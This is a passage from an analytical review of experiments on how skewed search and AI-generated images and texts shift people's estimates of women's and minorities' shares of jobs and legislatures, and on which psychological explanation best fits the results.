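Stauffer also came closer to changing the belief itself. In 2018, respondents estimated women's share of seats in Congress before the midterm elections and learned afterwards that women would hold 23.6 percent in the next Congress. Those who had guessed too low then felt more heard than before, and those who had guessed too high felt less heard. This is better evidence than a single survey, but it isn't a randomised experiment, because everyone received the correction. Someone in a bad mood might give a low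 estimate and feel ignored, then feel more heard by the second interview because their mood had improved, even if the correction had no effect.

Republicans were an exception in Rohrbach's September experiment. Skewed pages lowered their estimates about as much as other people's, but the indirect effect on their efficacy was not significant for any of the pages. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that Republicans care less about equal representation. That may be so, but only 27 percent of the sample were Republicans, which leaves roughly 50 for each page. Other subgroup results are also hard to explain, such as the lack of a significant indirect effect on women's efficacy when nonwhite women were scarce.

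In Stauffer's larger surveys, by contrast, higher estimates were associated with greater efficacy among Republican women in both 2016 and 2018, and among Republican men only in 2018. Stauffer also cites *All Male Panels* (Clayton, O’Brien and Piscopo 2018), a set of survey experiments, as evidence that women's presence in decision-making bodies can make institutions more legitimate in the eyes of both sexes and both parties. The Republican exception may therefore be due more to one small sample than to a difference among Republicans. A link can also be negative in some groups. Clark and Rogers found that white and other Americans who scored high on a scale of racial resentment thought worse of their state legislature if they believed it had more Black members.

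### Would the effect last?

Rohrbach and colleagues asked all their questions immediately after participants saw the page, so their experiments can't show how long the lower estimates lasted. Stauffer's surveys offer ambiguous evidence on this. People whose own senator or representative was a woman gave much the same estimates for Congress as everyone else, and so did people in states with more women in the legislature. In Clark and Rogers's survey, Americans overestimated women's share of Congress by an average of 12 percentage points, and only 28 percent came within five points of the actual figure.

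Experience with real politicians evidently does little to correct these estimates, so a false one could last a long time. But if being represented by a woman senator for years doesn't change someone's estimate, 20 seconds of pictures may not change it for long either. People may simply make up a number when asked, based on whatever they saw last.

The best evidence of lasting change comes from exposure to actual office-holders. Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009), in *Powerful Women*, studied village councils in India, where a quota reserved the post of chief councillor for a woman in randomly chosen councils. Because the choice was random, differences between villages can't be explained by some having been more progressive to begin with. The study covered 6,642 men and 6,568 women in West Bengal.

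In villages where a quota had never required a woman chief, people rated an imaginary woman leader as less effective than a man whose performance was described identically. Beaman and colleagues found that this bias disappeared in villages that had been through the quota, and that stereotypes about men's and women's roles weakened, but villagers still preferred male leaders as much as before. After ten years, women were more likely to stand for and win council seats where the quota had applied at the last two elections. Changed attitudes were only "one channel of influence" on those results, and experience in office may also have encouraged more women to run.

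The change was also not steady. Villagers rated their first woman chief as less effective, but not their second. A study that stopped after one term would have reached a much more negative conclusion. Similarly, the effect of seeing a single page of pictures may not predict the effect of years of searching.

The villagers could also watch a woman run the council, and they changed their opinion of how well women do the job. An image search that returns nine portraits of men and one of a woman gives no information about how well any of them governs.

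## Do AI-generated images and AI answers have the same effect?

The experiments on jobs and legislatures mostly used photographs of real people. A generated picture of a chief executive doesn't show a real person, and the user has usually asked for it in their own words. Either difference could make generated pictures more or less persuasive than search results. Several teams have tested how generated pictures affect people's judgements, but most measured choices or associations. Only one of the teams below showed people generated pictures and then asked them to estimate a group's share.

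### Financial managers from Stable Diffusion

For *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for headshots of a financial manager. Of the 100 pictures they used, 85 showed White men, 11 showed White women and 4 showed anyone else. Men hold 44 percent of these jobs in the US, and not all of those men are White. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel found in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that other prompts and generators produce different skews.

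The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 rounds, they saw six real faces (a man and a woman from each of three groups: White, Asian and Black) and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants then viewed the generated headshots in another 100 rounds, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. The other half viewed fractals (abstract patterns). Everyone then repeated the first task.

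After seeing the headshots, participants chose the White man 38.2 percent of the time, up from 32.4 percent. After seeing the fractals, the rate fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent, not a significant change. The two changes differ by 7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 13, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

Participants chose only the White man more often than before. They chose the Asian man about as often and the Black man slightly less often, and the Asian woman's share fell the most, from 20.2 to 17.1 percent. The pictures seem to have strengthened the link between financial managers and White men in particular. If they had strengthened the link with men in general, participants should have chosen the Asian and Black men more often too.

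Glickman and Sharot chose 1.5 seconds because people scroll past pictures about that quickly on their phones. But 100 rounds of three pictures add up to 300 views of the same job in two and a half minutes. Kay's participants saw eight pictures per job. Participants who saw headshots could also guess what the researchers were studying, while those who saw fractals had little basis for guessing. A better comparison group would have seen generated images of managers in the same proportions as the workforce.

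As in Vlasceanu and Amodio's studies, participants made choices rather than estimates, so the percentages can't be used to calculate how much weight they gave the images. Glickman and Sharot report that they replicated the finding in a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task, but they describe it in only one sentence of the main article, with the details in the supplement.

### Repeated use and the AI label

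The same paper includes experiments on whether a biased AI system's influence grows with use and whether it matters that people know the source is AI. These experiments used simpler tasks with right and wrong answers.

In one task, people glimpsed 12 faces and said whether they were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-classifying program on those answers, and it classified sets as "more sad" 65 percent of the time. Because the human answers were inconsistent, the program had little to learn from except their slight lean towards "sad", so it relied heavily on that lean.

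New participants then used the program for 300 rounds. In each round they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change theirs. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50 percent before they used the program to 61 percent in the last 50 rounds. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's answer for that round, so they were not just copying it.

Glickman and Sharot also varied where the answers came from and where participants thought they came from, with 50 people in each group:

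| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Average rise in "more sad" first answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 (not significant) |

People changed their answers two to three times as often when they believed they were disagreeing with an AI system rather than another person. This belief had less effect on their first answers. It made the bias in those answers grow faster over time but did not significantly change the average increase. The actual source had more effect on first answers, probably because the AI system's answers were both more biased and more consistent than other people's.

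In another task, which tested whether people notice the influence, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling from left to right. They worked with three algorithms in turn: one accurate, one erratic and one that overstated the percentage by 25 percentage points on average. After working with the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates were about 2 points higher than before. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm, for five times as many rounds. Their bias averaged 5 points and was still growing.

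Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equal influence from both. People therefore underestimated the biased algorithm's influence relative to the accurate one's, but this does not show that they failed to notice it at all. The finding also comes from a task that used dots, and someone who has just seen 300 pictures of mostly White men may find the pattern easier to spot. Glickman and Sharot did not establish how long any of these effects last.

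### Labels on pictures

When an algorithm answers a question, such as how many dots are in an image, people may defer to it because they think computers are good at such tasks. A picture of an accountant doesn't answer a question, so labeling it as AI-generated might matter less. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) tested this in four preregistered experiments on US participants.

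In the experiment on gender, participants saw six AI-generated pictures of an accountant, a mathematician or a tailor. The pictures showed either six men or three men and three women. The researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. Participants noted each person's age, gender and race, then estimated what percentage of US workers in that job are men. A separate group of 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

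People who saw six men gave higher estimates than those who saw no pictures, and people who saw the even split gave lower ones. In a similar experiment, people estimated what percentage of chefs, dietitians or journalists are White. The mixed page lowered their estimates, but a page of six White people did not significantly raise them. In the other two experiments, uniform pictures raised people's estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads, while varied pictures lowered them.

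The label made no significant difference in any of the four. AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the effect comes entirely from what the pictures show. That conclusion is too strong, because they planned their sample to detect an effect of half a standard deviation and could have missed a smaller one. They also compared AI with an artist, who can make people up too, so the result doesn't show whether generated pictures are less persuasive than photographs of real accountants.

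People do pay attention to such labels in other settings. In an experiment with 817 US adults, *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* found that disclosing that AI made a headshot lowered people's ratings of its quality. But people can rate a picture lower and still be influenced by who it shows.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe lower estimates as less biased, but lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate. On their mixed page for race, only one person in six was White, although most Americans are White. Compared with the US population, that page was also skewed, in the opposite direction from the page of six White people.

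### Balanced and reversed pictures

If skewed pictures can strengthen a stereotype, balanced ones might weaken it. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 1,881 participants. The researchers told participants they were trying out a new image generator. Participants picked prompts from a menu and saw four pictures for each. The menu included 12 jobs, six that people associate with men, such as physicist, and six with women, such as nurse. Stable Diffusion XL generated the pictures, but the researchers controlled how many showed men and how many showed women.

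Afterwards, participants took an implicit association test that measured how strongly they linked men, rather than women, with brilliance. A higher score means a stronger link.

| Pictures of people at work | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only pictures of objects) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None (test only) | | 0.18 | |
| All four fit the stereotype | 0.18 | | |
| Three fit the stereotype, one picked at random | 0.15 | | |
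| Two men and two women | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not raise the score, and evenly split ones did not lower it. Pictures that contradicted the stereotype, such as four female physicists, clearly lowered the score in Study 1. In Study 2, the drop was barely significant compared with people who took only the test, and not significant compared with people who saw objects. The drop disappeared in Study 3.

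Sim and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage of diversity programmes and AI in February 2025, when they ran Study 3, may have left people less receptive. The first result could also have been partly luck. Across the three studies, people who saw reversed pictures scored on average about 0.04 lower than those who saw objects, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The pictures also had no significant effect on how strongly participants said they associated genius with men. But the researchers didn't ask who holds the jobs, so these null results don't contradict the shifts AlDahoul and colleagues found in estimated shares. The pictures in Rohrbach's experiments also changed people's estimates but not which traits they wanted in a leader.

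### Warnings about bias

*Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments in which 2,994 US adults chose among AI-generated pictures. People were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when more of the options were stereotyped. Some of this increase would occur even if people chose at random. If three of four pictures show men, for example, a random choice has a 75 percent chance of being a picture of a man. The choices alone are therefore weak evidence that people's beliefs changed.

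People who knew about the stereotypes corrected their choices only when they considered a stereotype harmful. This is a problem for warnings about pictures of jobs, because people may well consider a picture of a male engineer harmless, and the skew appears only when someone counts many such pictures.

Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, tried to make that kind of skew visible. They merged many generated pictures of, say, a doctor into one composite face, then showed some participants the composites and others the same information in a table. Among 291 US adults, both formats lowered trust in AI output by roughly 0.6 standard deviations and lowered the belief that AI treats groups equally by about as much. They did not ask participants how many doctors are women. A person could trust a generator less and still be influenced by its pictures, just as people who distrust advertisements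 may still buy the product. Glickman and Sharot propose that awareness might reduce the influence of biased AI, but they present this as an idea to test.

### Written answers

A chatbot can describe who holds an office without showing a picture of anyone. If a user asks who sits in a parliament, the chatbot might give the exact percentage of women, which would correct a false belief, or it might name five members as examples, all of them men. None of the text experiments below tested answers like these. The closest one was about judgements of people's character.

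Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ran four experiments with 782 participants. Participants saw strangers' faces and picked the character traits that seemed to fit. Earlier raters had scored how strongly they associated each trait with men or women, so the researchers could measure how stereotyped each participant's choices were. After 24 faces, participants judged 24 new ones with recommendations they believed came from AI. In the first two experiments, the recommendations were two highlighted traits that the researchers had selected in advance. In the other two, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each person based on traits the researchers had supplied.

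Stereotyped recommendations made participants' choices more stereotyped than before. Recommendations that gave typically male traits to women and typically female traits to men eliminated the original bias and even reversed it. Recommendations that reinforced the stereotype influenced participants more than those that challenged it, but the latter had more effect when GPT-3.5 wrote a description than when participants saw only highlighted traits.

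Sim and colleagues found the opposite imbalance with pictures, as only the reversed pictures had any effect. The difference may come from how the studies measured effects. In the first two of Allan's experiments, participants could see the recommended traits while they chose, so accepting them was easy, especially when they matched a first impression. Participants did not then choose again without recommendations, so those experiments can't show whether they changed their minds or only followed advice. Sim and colleagues, by contrast, took the pictures away before the test.

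Biased text may also meet some resistance. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 study of Google's autocomplete, found that people who did not know the source of statements about gender agreed more with unbiased ones than with AI-generated ones. But an openly biased sentence is easier to reject than a subtle pattern. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* describes such a pattern in résumés written by ChatGPT. When researchers had it write and rate about 35,000 résumés, it portrayed the women as slightly younger and less experienced than the men, a
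difference that would give someone reading a single résumé no reason to object.

### What might make generation different from search

Writing a prompt could make people look more closely at the result, or lead them to blame their own wording for what they get. Sim's experiments came closest to ordinary use because participants chose from a menu of prompts, but everyone who saw pictures had chosen a prompt. To isolate the effect of requesting a picture, researchers would have to show the same pictures to people who had requested them and people who had not, which none of the experiments above did.

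Knowing that the people in an image are invented could weaken its effect, because a generated face, unlike a photograph of a real member of parliament, is not evidence of who sits there. Yet participants' choices still shifted in Glickman and Sharot's study, even though they were told that Stable Diffusion had made the headshots. Generated faces can also affect how people judge real ones. In an experiment with 570 participants, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) found that people who had seen AI-generated faces gave lower ratings to the real job candidates they saw next. That effect concerns attractiveness, not how many people of each group hold a job. A direct test of whether it matters that the people are invented would show all participants the same faces and tell half the participants that the people are real.

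Generators also tend to show fewer pictures at once. Suppose women appear in a quarter of a generator's pictures of chief executives, and each picture is independent of the others. A user who gets ten pictures has a 6 percent chance of seeing no women. With four pictures the chance is 32 percent, and with one it is 75 percent. About a quarter of users who get four pictures will see at least two women. Users who get small sets from the same generator can therefore see very different shares of women, even though the average is the same. People may also give less weight to one picture than to ten. AlDahoul's participants saw six pictures, Sim's saw four per job and Glickman and Sharot's saw 300 in total, but no team varied the number of pictures while keeping the displayed share constant.

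Finally, a user who dislikes the result can ask for another. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked 719 US adults how many out of ten people in groups such as chief executives, firefighters and nurses are men or women. Each participant then saw 11 generated pictures of ten people from one group, ranging from no women to ten, and said which mix was appropriate. On average, people wanted a mix close to the one they believed was real, and they did not prefer an even split for any group. Sim and colleagues similarly found that 44 percent of participants wanted generators to match the real proportions, while 32 percent preferred equal numbers.

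If people ask for changes mainly when a picture clashes with what they already believe, the revised pictures will tend to confirm their beliefs, including false ones. A chatbot that remembers earlier requests could make some of these changes without being asked. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this from interviews with 17 people. Using a language model to rewrite prompts cut the researchers' measure of stereotyping in pictures of jobs by 69 percent, but interviewees often felt that the stereotyped pictures fitted the prompt better. These studies measured preferences, so they don't show whether revising pictures protects beliefs or entrenches them. To find out, researchers would have to let some participants ask for changes, give others the first result, and then ask both groups for an estimated share.

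## Do the experiments show agenda-setting, priming or simple learning?

Rohrbach's participants looked for 20 seconds at a page showing nine men for every woman. They then estimated women's share of the legislature at about 11 points lower than people who had seen a balanced page. At least four processes could produce that gap.

One possible explanation is stereotype priming, which requires people to already hold a stereotype of politicians as men. Arendt's *Corrupt politicians* gives an example from Austria, where heavy news coverage of scandals may have linked "politician" with "corrupt" in people's memories, so that later coverage can reactivate the link.

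Viewers may instead have learned from the page, treating the people on it as a sample of the legislature and revising their estimate of its makeup.

Another possibility is anchoring, in which a number already in mind pulls a later estimate towards it, even when the number has nothing to do with the question. A viewer who noticed "one in ten" might have started from 10 percent and adjusted upwards too little.

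Viewers may instead have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who sees a page full of men and is then asked about the percentage of women can easily work out which answer would fit.

Which process is at work matters a good deal outside the laboratory. A belief that someone has learned could last for months, whereas an activated stereotype may fade before the person next thinks about politics. If the whole effect came from guessing the purpose, ordinary searches would have no such effect at all. The four explanations make different predictions:

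| Explanation | After a delay | When people know the subject well | When people distrust the source | With repeated pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activated stereotype | Fades | Still works if the stereotype is strong | Little difference | Each page renews the effect |
| Learning from a sample | Lasts until people forget or learn otherwise | Smaller | Smaller | Grows with new pictures, but by less each time |
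| Anchoring | Fades once the number is out of mind | Smaller | Little difference | Little growth |
| Guessing the purpose | Disappears in a survey that seems unrelated | Probably smaller | Depends on how obvious the purpose is | May grow as the purpose becomes clearer |

These predictions are rough. For example, researchers disagree on how fast activation fades, although a guide to media priming by AURA Lab, a university research group, cites a 2007 meta-analysis that found priming effects reliable but generally short-lived.

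### How much should ten pictures count?

Only the learning explanation predicts a particular size for the effect. It starts from the same formula as Kay's 7 percent,

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × (prior estimate) + *w* × (displayed share),

where *w* is the weight on the images. Suppose a viewer is as sure of the prior estimate as if they had already seen *m* randomly chosen members of the legislature. The page shows them *n* more. Pooling the two groups gives

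new estimate = (*m* × prior estimate + *n* × displayed share) / (*m* + *n*),

which is the same formula with *w* = *n* / (*n* + *m*).

Suppose someone believes that women hold 30 percent of the seats, and that belief carries as much weight as having seen 30 members, nine of them women. The page adds ten people, one of them a woman, so the new estimate is ten women out of 40, or 25 percent, and *w* is 0.25. If the belief were a vague impression with the weight of five members, *w* would be 0.67 and the estimate would fall to about 17 percent. If the person had read the official figure last week and their belief had the weight of 1,000 members, the estimate would barely move from 30 percent.

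A sensible viewer would also consider that search results aren't a random sample, because famous members turn up more often than obscure ones. If the viewer gives each picture half the weight of a random draw, ten pictures should count as only five draws. In the first example, that reduces *w* to 0.14 and leaves the estimate at about 27 percent.

The formula also gives the strength of participants' prior beliefs. A weight of 0.28 on about ten people implies that the prior beliefs of Rohrbach's participants counted as much as information about roughly 26 members of the legislature. In Kay and colleagues' experiment, a weight of 0.07 on eight pictures implies prior beliefs equivalent to information about 106 or so workers. It is quite plausible that people know more about the jobs around them than about who sits in a legislature.

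People don't do this arithmetic. *Inflation Expectations, Learning and Supermarket Prices* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2017) reports survey experiments in which people in places with low inflation held weaker prior beliefs about the inflation rate, so the strength of a belief does depend on circumstances. But even when participants had official statistics readily available, they gave significant weight to less accurate sources, such as their memories of supermarket prices. People might similarly give too much weight to ten memorable faces.

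### Comparing the experiments

The table applies the formula to five experiments. Kay and colleagues reported their figure, and the others follow from simple divisions of published results.

| Experiment | What participants answered | Calculation | *w* (this reference's own rough calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Percentage of women in familiar jobs | Regression coefficient for the displayed share | 0.07 |
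| Glickman and Sharot | Which of six people is most likely to be a financial manager | 5.8-point rise in choices of the White man ÷ 52.6-point gap between first choices and pictures | 0.11 |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Which gender they associate with a job, and how strongly | 0.06 difference in associations ÷ 0.42 difference in uploads | 0.14 |
| Rohrbach and colleagues | Percentage of women in a legislature | 11.0 to 11.6 points ÷ 40-point difference between pages | 0.27 to 0.29 |
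| Vlasceanu and Amodio | Whether a man or a woman is more likely to hold an unfamiliar job | 27 points ÷ 40-point difference between pages | 0.68 |

Only Kay's and Rohrbach's teams asked for a percentage, so only their figures are weights in the strict sense. The other three measure how far a different kind of answer moved towards the pictures.

Even Kay's figure needs a small adjustment, because the formula requires the two regression coefficients to add up to 1 and they add up to 0.87. Rescaling them gives a *w* of 0.08.

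The figures for Glickman and Sharot and for Guilbeault and colleagues depend on debatable choices. Subtracting the small fall among people who saw fractals raises Glickman and Sharot's figure from 0.11 to 0.13. For Guilbeault and colleagues, the 0.42 covers only what participants chose to upload, so what they saw on the results page could have been more or less gendered.

The 0.68 is the least trustworthy number in the table. Allowing for slightly different starting points lowers it to 0.58. The formula also clearly doesn't fit these answers. After a page that was half women, the proportion of Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants who named a woman rose from 39 to 58 percent, but under the formula it could not have risen past 50 percent.

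Part of the 0.68 also comes from the forced choice between a man and a woman. Suppose participants named a woman whenever they thought women held more than half of the jobs, and their estimates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average estimates would then have to differ by only about 10 points for 31 percent to name a woman after the mostly male page and 58 percent after the balanced one. That gives a *w* of 0.26, slightly below the figure for legislatures. Opinions may well be more spread out for jobs that nobody has heard of, and a standard deviation of 25 points would give a *w* of 0.44.

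### Do the unfamiliar jobs favour learning?

If people are learning from the images, the effect should be large when they know little, and the largest figure in the table is for two unfamiliar jobs, wig-makers and gem-cutters. But much of that figure may come from the form of the question. Anchoring and demand effects should also be stronger for unfamiliar jobs, since people who have no idea of the answer will rely on whatever cues they are given. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence for learning in particular.

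The direction of the effect is better evidence of learning. When Vlasceanu and Amodio showed pages with seven women for every three men, participants came to think of the typical worker as a woman. It is hard to see which stereotype those pages could have activated. Few Americans have any image of a lapidary (a gem cutter), and participants had tended to assume that such workers were men. Counter-stereotypical pictures might weaken that assumption, but that alone would only bring answers back to an even split. Participants went past an even split, so they must have learned something new from the pages.

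Participants may also have guessed the study's purpose from the changing mix of men and women, although questions about the workers' salary, age, friendliness and intelligence partly disguised it.

Learning does not explain why some pages have much more influence than others. If Rohrbach's US participants started at about 29 percent, the mostly male page had a weight of roughly 0.4 and the balanced page only 0.15, whereas in Vlasceanu and Amodio's first test the balanced page had far more influence. Allan and colleagues found that recommendations that reinforced stereotypes influenced people more than those that challenged them. Viewers may give less weight to a page they find hard to believe. That would fit the result for legislatures, because a half-female House doesn't match the one people know, and the result for unfamiliar jobs, because a balanced page contradicts nothing people know.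 An activated stereotype could explain the stronger effect of the mostly male House, but not that of the balanced page of wig-makers.

### Evidence against the other explanations

Rohrbach's September experiment provides the best evidence against a purely stereotype-based explanation. If a page activates the image of a politician as a white man, a page with few nonwhite politicians should also lower estimates for women. Such a page had no significant effect on estimates for women. People responded to the group that was scarce on the page they saw, as would be expected if they were learning from it.

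The same result also counts against a simple form of anchoring, in which someone with "one in ten" in mind would give lower answers to any question about a percentage, including the one about women. Anchoring could still explain the result if viewers used a separate anchor for each question, since the page with few nonwhite politicians was half female. But those viewers would have noted each group's share and used it to answer the question about that group, which is very close to learning.

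The September experiment didn't ask people for a first answer, so it also rules out a large influence from such answers. Numbers that people took from the page could still have had a large influence.

None of this rules out demand effects. A participant who noticed that the page had few nonwhite politicians could have guessed that the question about nonwhite politicians was the important one. In September, at least, participants saw only one page and had not already answered the same question, so they had no comparison that could reveal the purpose. Kay and colleagues hid their purpose better, with unrelated questions and a two-week gap, and found a much smaller effect. The effect may have been smaller because the jobs were familiar or because the purpose was better hidden, and we can't tell which from these two experiments.

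Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots is harder to explain by demand effects, because participants could earn a bonus of up to £2 for performing well, yet their answers still drifted towards those of the biased algorithm. After participants worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Each round showed a new set of dots, so anchoring on the algorithm's last answer would not have helped, and participants must have learned something about the task. But estimating moving dots under time pressure is very different from forming a belief about who holds a job, and participants kept receiving answers from a system they could take for an expert.

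If viewers are learning from the images, their trust in the source should matter, but the evidence on this is mixed. People in the emotion task deferred more to what they believed was an AI system. In AlDahoul's experiments, it made no significant difference whether the label named an AI system or an artist as the source. Neither label suggested a reliable one, though, so viewers had no strong reason to trust one more than the other. Nobody has yet told half of the viewers that the people pictured are a random sample and the other half that an advertising agency picked them.

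Guilbeault and colleagues call their effect priming. They point out that jobs with more strongly gendered uploads also had more strongly gendered ratings (a correlation of 0.56), but learning would produce the same pattern. They found a more interesting result when they compared people who uploaded a gendered picture with people who uploaded a gendered text about the same jobs. The average strength of association was 0.41 for pictures and 0.35 for texts, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how gendered the available pictures and texts were. If viewers simply counted examples, a male engineer in a photograph should influence them as much as one in a sentence.

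That suggests pictures have some extra influence, though it doesn't show that they activate stereotypes. Pictures are often easier to remember than text, so the availability heuristic would also give them more weight. And because participants chose what to upload, those who picked gendered pictures may have differed from those who picked gendered texts.

### Repeated pages and lasting effects

Under the learning explanation, each page should have less influence than the one before, because the viewer's belief now rests on more people. After *k* pages of *n* new pictures,

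*w* = *kn* / (*kn* + *m*).

With Kay's figures, viewers would need to see about 13 pages to close half the gap between their first estimate and the displayed share, and about 53 pages to close four-fifths of it. This assumes every page shows new people and viewers forget nothing. Seeing the same eight photographs 13 times should teach them no more than seeing them once, although it could keep a stereotype active.

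The dot experiments provide the clearest evidence that repetition matters. Over 30 rounds with the biased algorithm, Glickman and Sharot's participants moved an average of 8 percent of the way towards its error. In the longer follow-up, the average was 20 percent over 150 rounds, and the bias grew by about a point with every 30 rounds. Five blocks of 30 rounds are too few to show whether the growth would have slowed, as the formula predicts. All of this happened within one session, so it is evidence only about repetition over minutes.

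Experiments on pictures of people have tested repetition even less. Guilbeault's participants searched for each job only once, and Glickman and Sharot measured choices only before the first headshot and after the last. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that repeated searches may have a cumulative effect. This is reasonable, but they did not test it, since their participants saw only one page of results per job.

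Müller et al. (2026), in *Priming effects of emotion based group stigmatization in the news*, studied news about ethnic groups using many different stimuli. They found that even subtle associations in everyday reporting can activate stigmatising thoughts or feelings, but they stress the limits of what a single exposure can do. If one exposure has only a small effect, a single-page experiment could miss a process that matters over years, or detect a brief reaction that does not accumulate.

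There is even less evidence on whether the effects last. Kay's, Rohrbach's and AlDahoul's teams all asked participants to estimate the share right after showing them the pictures. The only delayed measure is Guilbeault's implicit test three days later. Nobody knows whether the 11-point gap for legislatures would last until the next day.

### What this means for the older theories

Classic agenda-setting remains untested for pictures of this kind. *Algorithmic Agenda Setting* examined the prominence of topics, rather than portraits, in Google's search results during the 2020 US election. Rohrbach's August experiment came closest. Participants reported how important they considered stereotypically masculine and feminine political issues, and there was no detectable effect. They were not asked the more relevant question of whether the shortage of women in the legislature is itself an important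 problem.

Attribute agenda-setting has some support. It predicts that "male" will become a more prominent part of people's picture of a job or office, and both Guilbeault's slider and Vlasceanu and Amodio's question about the typical worker come close to measuring this. But both questions mention gender, so they can't show that gender would have come to mind without a prompt. A simple test would be to ask people to describe a typical member of parliament in a few sentences and count how many write "he".

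Nobody has tested issue priming either. A test would check whether women's share of seats affects people's judgments of the legislature more after they see a skewed page. Rohrbach and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check whether people's estimates of women's share are more strongly linked to feeling heard among those who saw the skewed page. But feeling heard is only a rough substitute for a rating of the legislature, and a stronger link could also mean that people had adjusted one answer to fit the other, as Lenz argued about campaign issues.

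Stereotype priming may contribute to these effects, but it can't explain all of them. Priming would mainly affect how people judge the next individual, so their choices of faces and job applicants are more relevant than the shares they estimated. Those choices did shift, but simple learning could also explain that. A person who has just learned that most gem-cutters are women will expect the next one to be a woman, even without an activated stereotype.

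The experiments show that pictures can change people's estimates of who holds a job, but cultivation also requires those changes to last and build up over a longer period. Arendt and Northup's *Effects of Long-Term Exposure to News Stereotypes on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* used three studies in the United States and Austria to test the idea that regular exposure to stereotyped news changes people's gut feelings about a group, which may then influence the opinions they state. The studies measured attitudes, so they can't show how years of skewed pictures affect estimates of who holds a job.

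Simple learning best explains the shares people estimated. Without any of the older theories, it accounts for why estimates shift in both directions, why the effects are limited to the group that is scarce on the page, and why they are smaller for familiar jobs than for legislatures. Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, are still a serious alternative explanation for the size of the shift, and perhaps for most of it in the experiments that did least to hide their purpose.

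### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could first ask participants what percentage of people in a familiar job, an obscure job and a legislature are women. They should mix these questions in among many others, as Richter and colleagues did to stop one answer from anchoring the next. They should also ask how sure people are. If someone answers 30 percent and is 90 percent sure that the truth lies between 20 and 40, their estimate is about as precise as one based on a random sample of 56 people. If that person then sees ten pictures, the learning formula predicts that the pictures will have a weight of about 0.15 in their new estimate. The researchers could publish this prediction for every participant before showing anyone a picture.

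Two weeks later, the researchers would randomly assign people to see either five pictures or 20, with the same share of women in each set. If people learn from the pictures, the shift should be larger after 20, but if they anchor on the percentage, the number of pictures should make no difference. The researchers would also tell some viewers that the pictures were a random sample from an official list, and others that a designer had picked them for a brochure. If people are learning, the brochure pictures should influence them much less than the random sample.

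Another group would see nine blue cars and one red one, and a comparison group would see five of each. Both would then estimate the percentage of women in the legislature. If the people who saw mostly blue cars gave lower estimates, anchoring would be the cause, since cars are no evidence about politicians and don't activate a stereotype of them. To measure demand effects, the researchers could tell some participants that they expect the page to lower estimates and others that they expect it to raise them. If these hints made little difference, participants' own guesses about the study's purpose would probably not matter much either. Paying for accurate estimates would give everyone a reason to ignore such guesses.

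To test repetition, some participants would see one page and others would see a page every day for two weeks, with either new faces each time or the same ones. Each group would need a comparison group that saw balanced pages on the same schedule. Half of the participants would give their estimates immediately, and the other half a month later, in a survey under a different name that didn't mention the pictures. In the later survey, participants should also describe a typical member of parliament, say how important women's representation is as an issue, and rate the parliament overall, to test the older theories as well.

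Such an experiment would have to be large. The estimates in Rohrbach's August experiment had a standard deviation of about 12 points around the true share. If an 11-point gap shrank to 3 points after a month, researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the remaining gap.

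## How can researchers know what each user was shown?

When McCombs and Shaw studied Chapel Hill, they could read the same newspapers as the town's voters. Every copy of an edition had the same front page, and everyone who watched a network's evening news saw the same stories in the same order. The researchers could therefore learn what thousands of people had been shown from a single copy or recording, though not which stories each person had skipped.

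Two people who search for the same parliament can get different pictures, and the results may change when one of them reloads the page, so only one person may ever see a given page of results. An image generator creates its pictures only when someone asks for them. Researchers who want to know whether pictures changed a person's beliefs have to find out what that person saw, and they can't look it up in back issues as they could with a newspaper.

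### How an accurate average can mislead

Suppose women hold 30 percent of the seats in a parliament, and two users both know this. One user's results show 10 percent women and the other's show 50 percent. An audit that averages the two kinds of page arrives at 30 percent and reports no skew. With a weight on the images of 0.27, the low end of the range for Rohrbach's experiments on legislatures, the users' new estimates are

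0.73 × 30 + 0.27 × 10 = 24.6 percent

0.73 × 30 + 0.27 × 50 = 35.4 percent.

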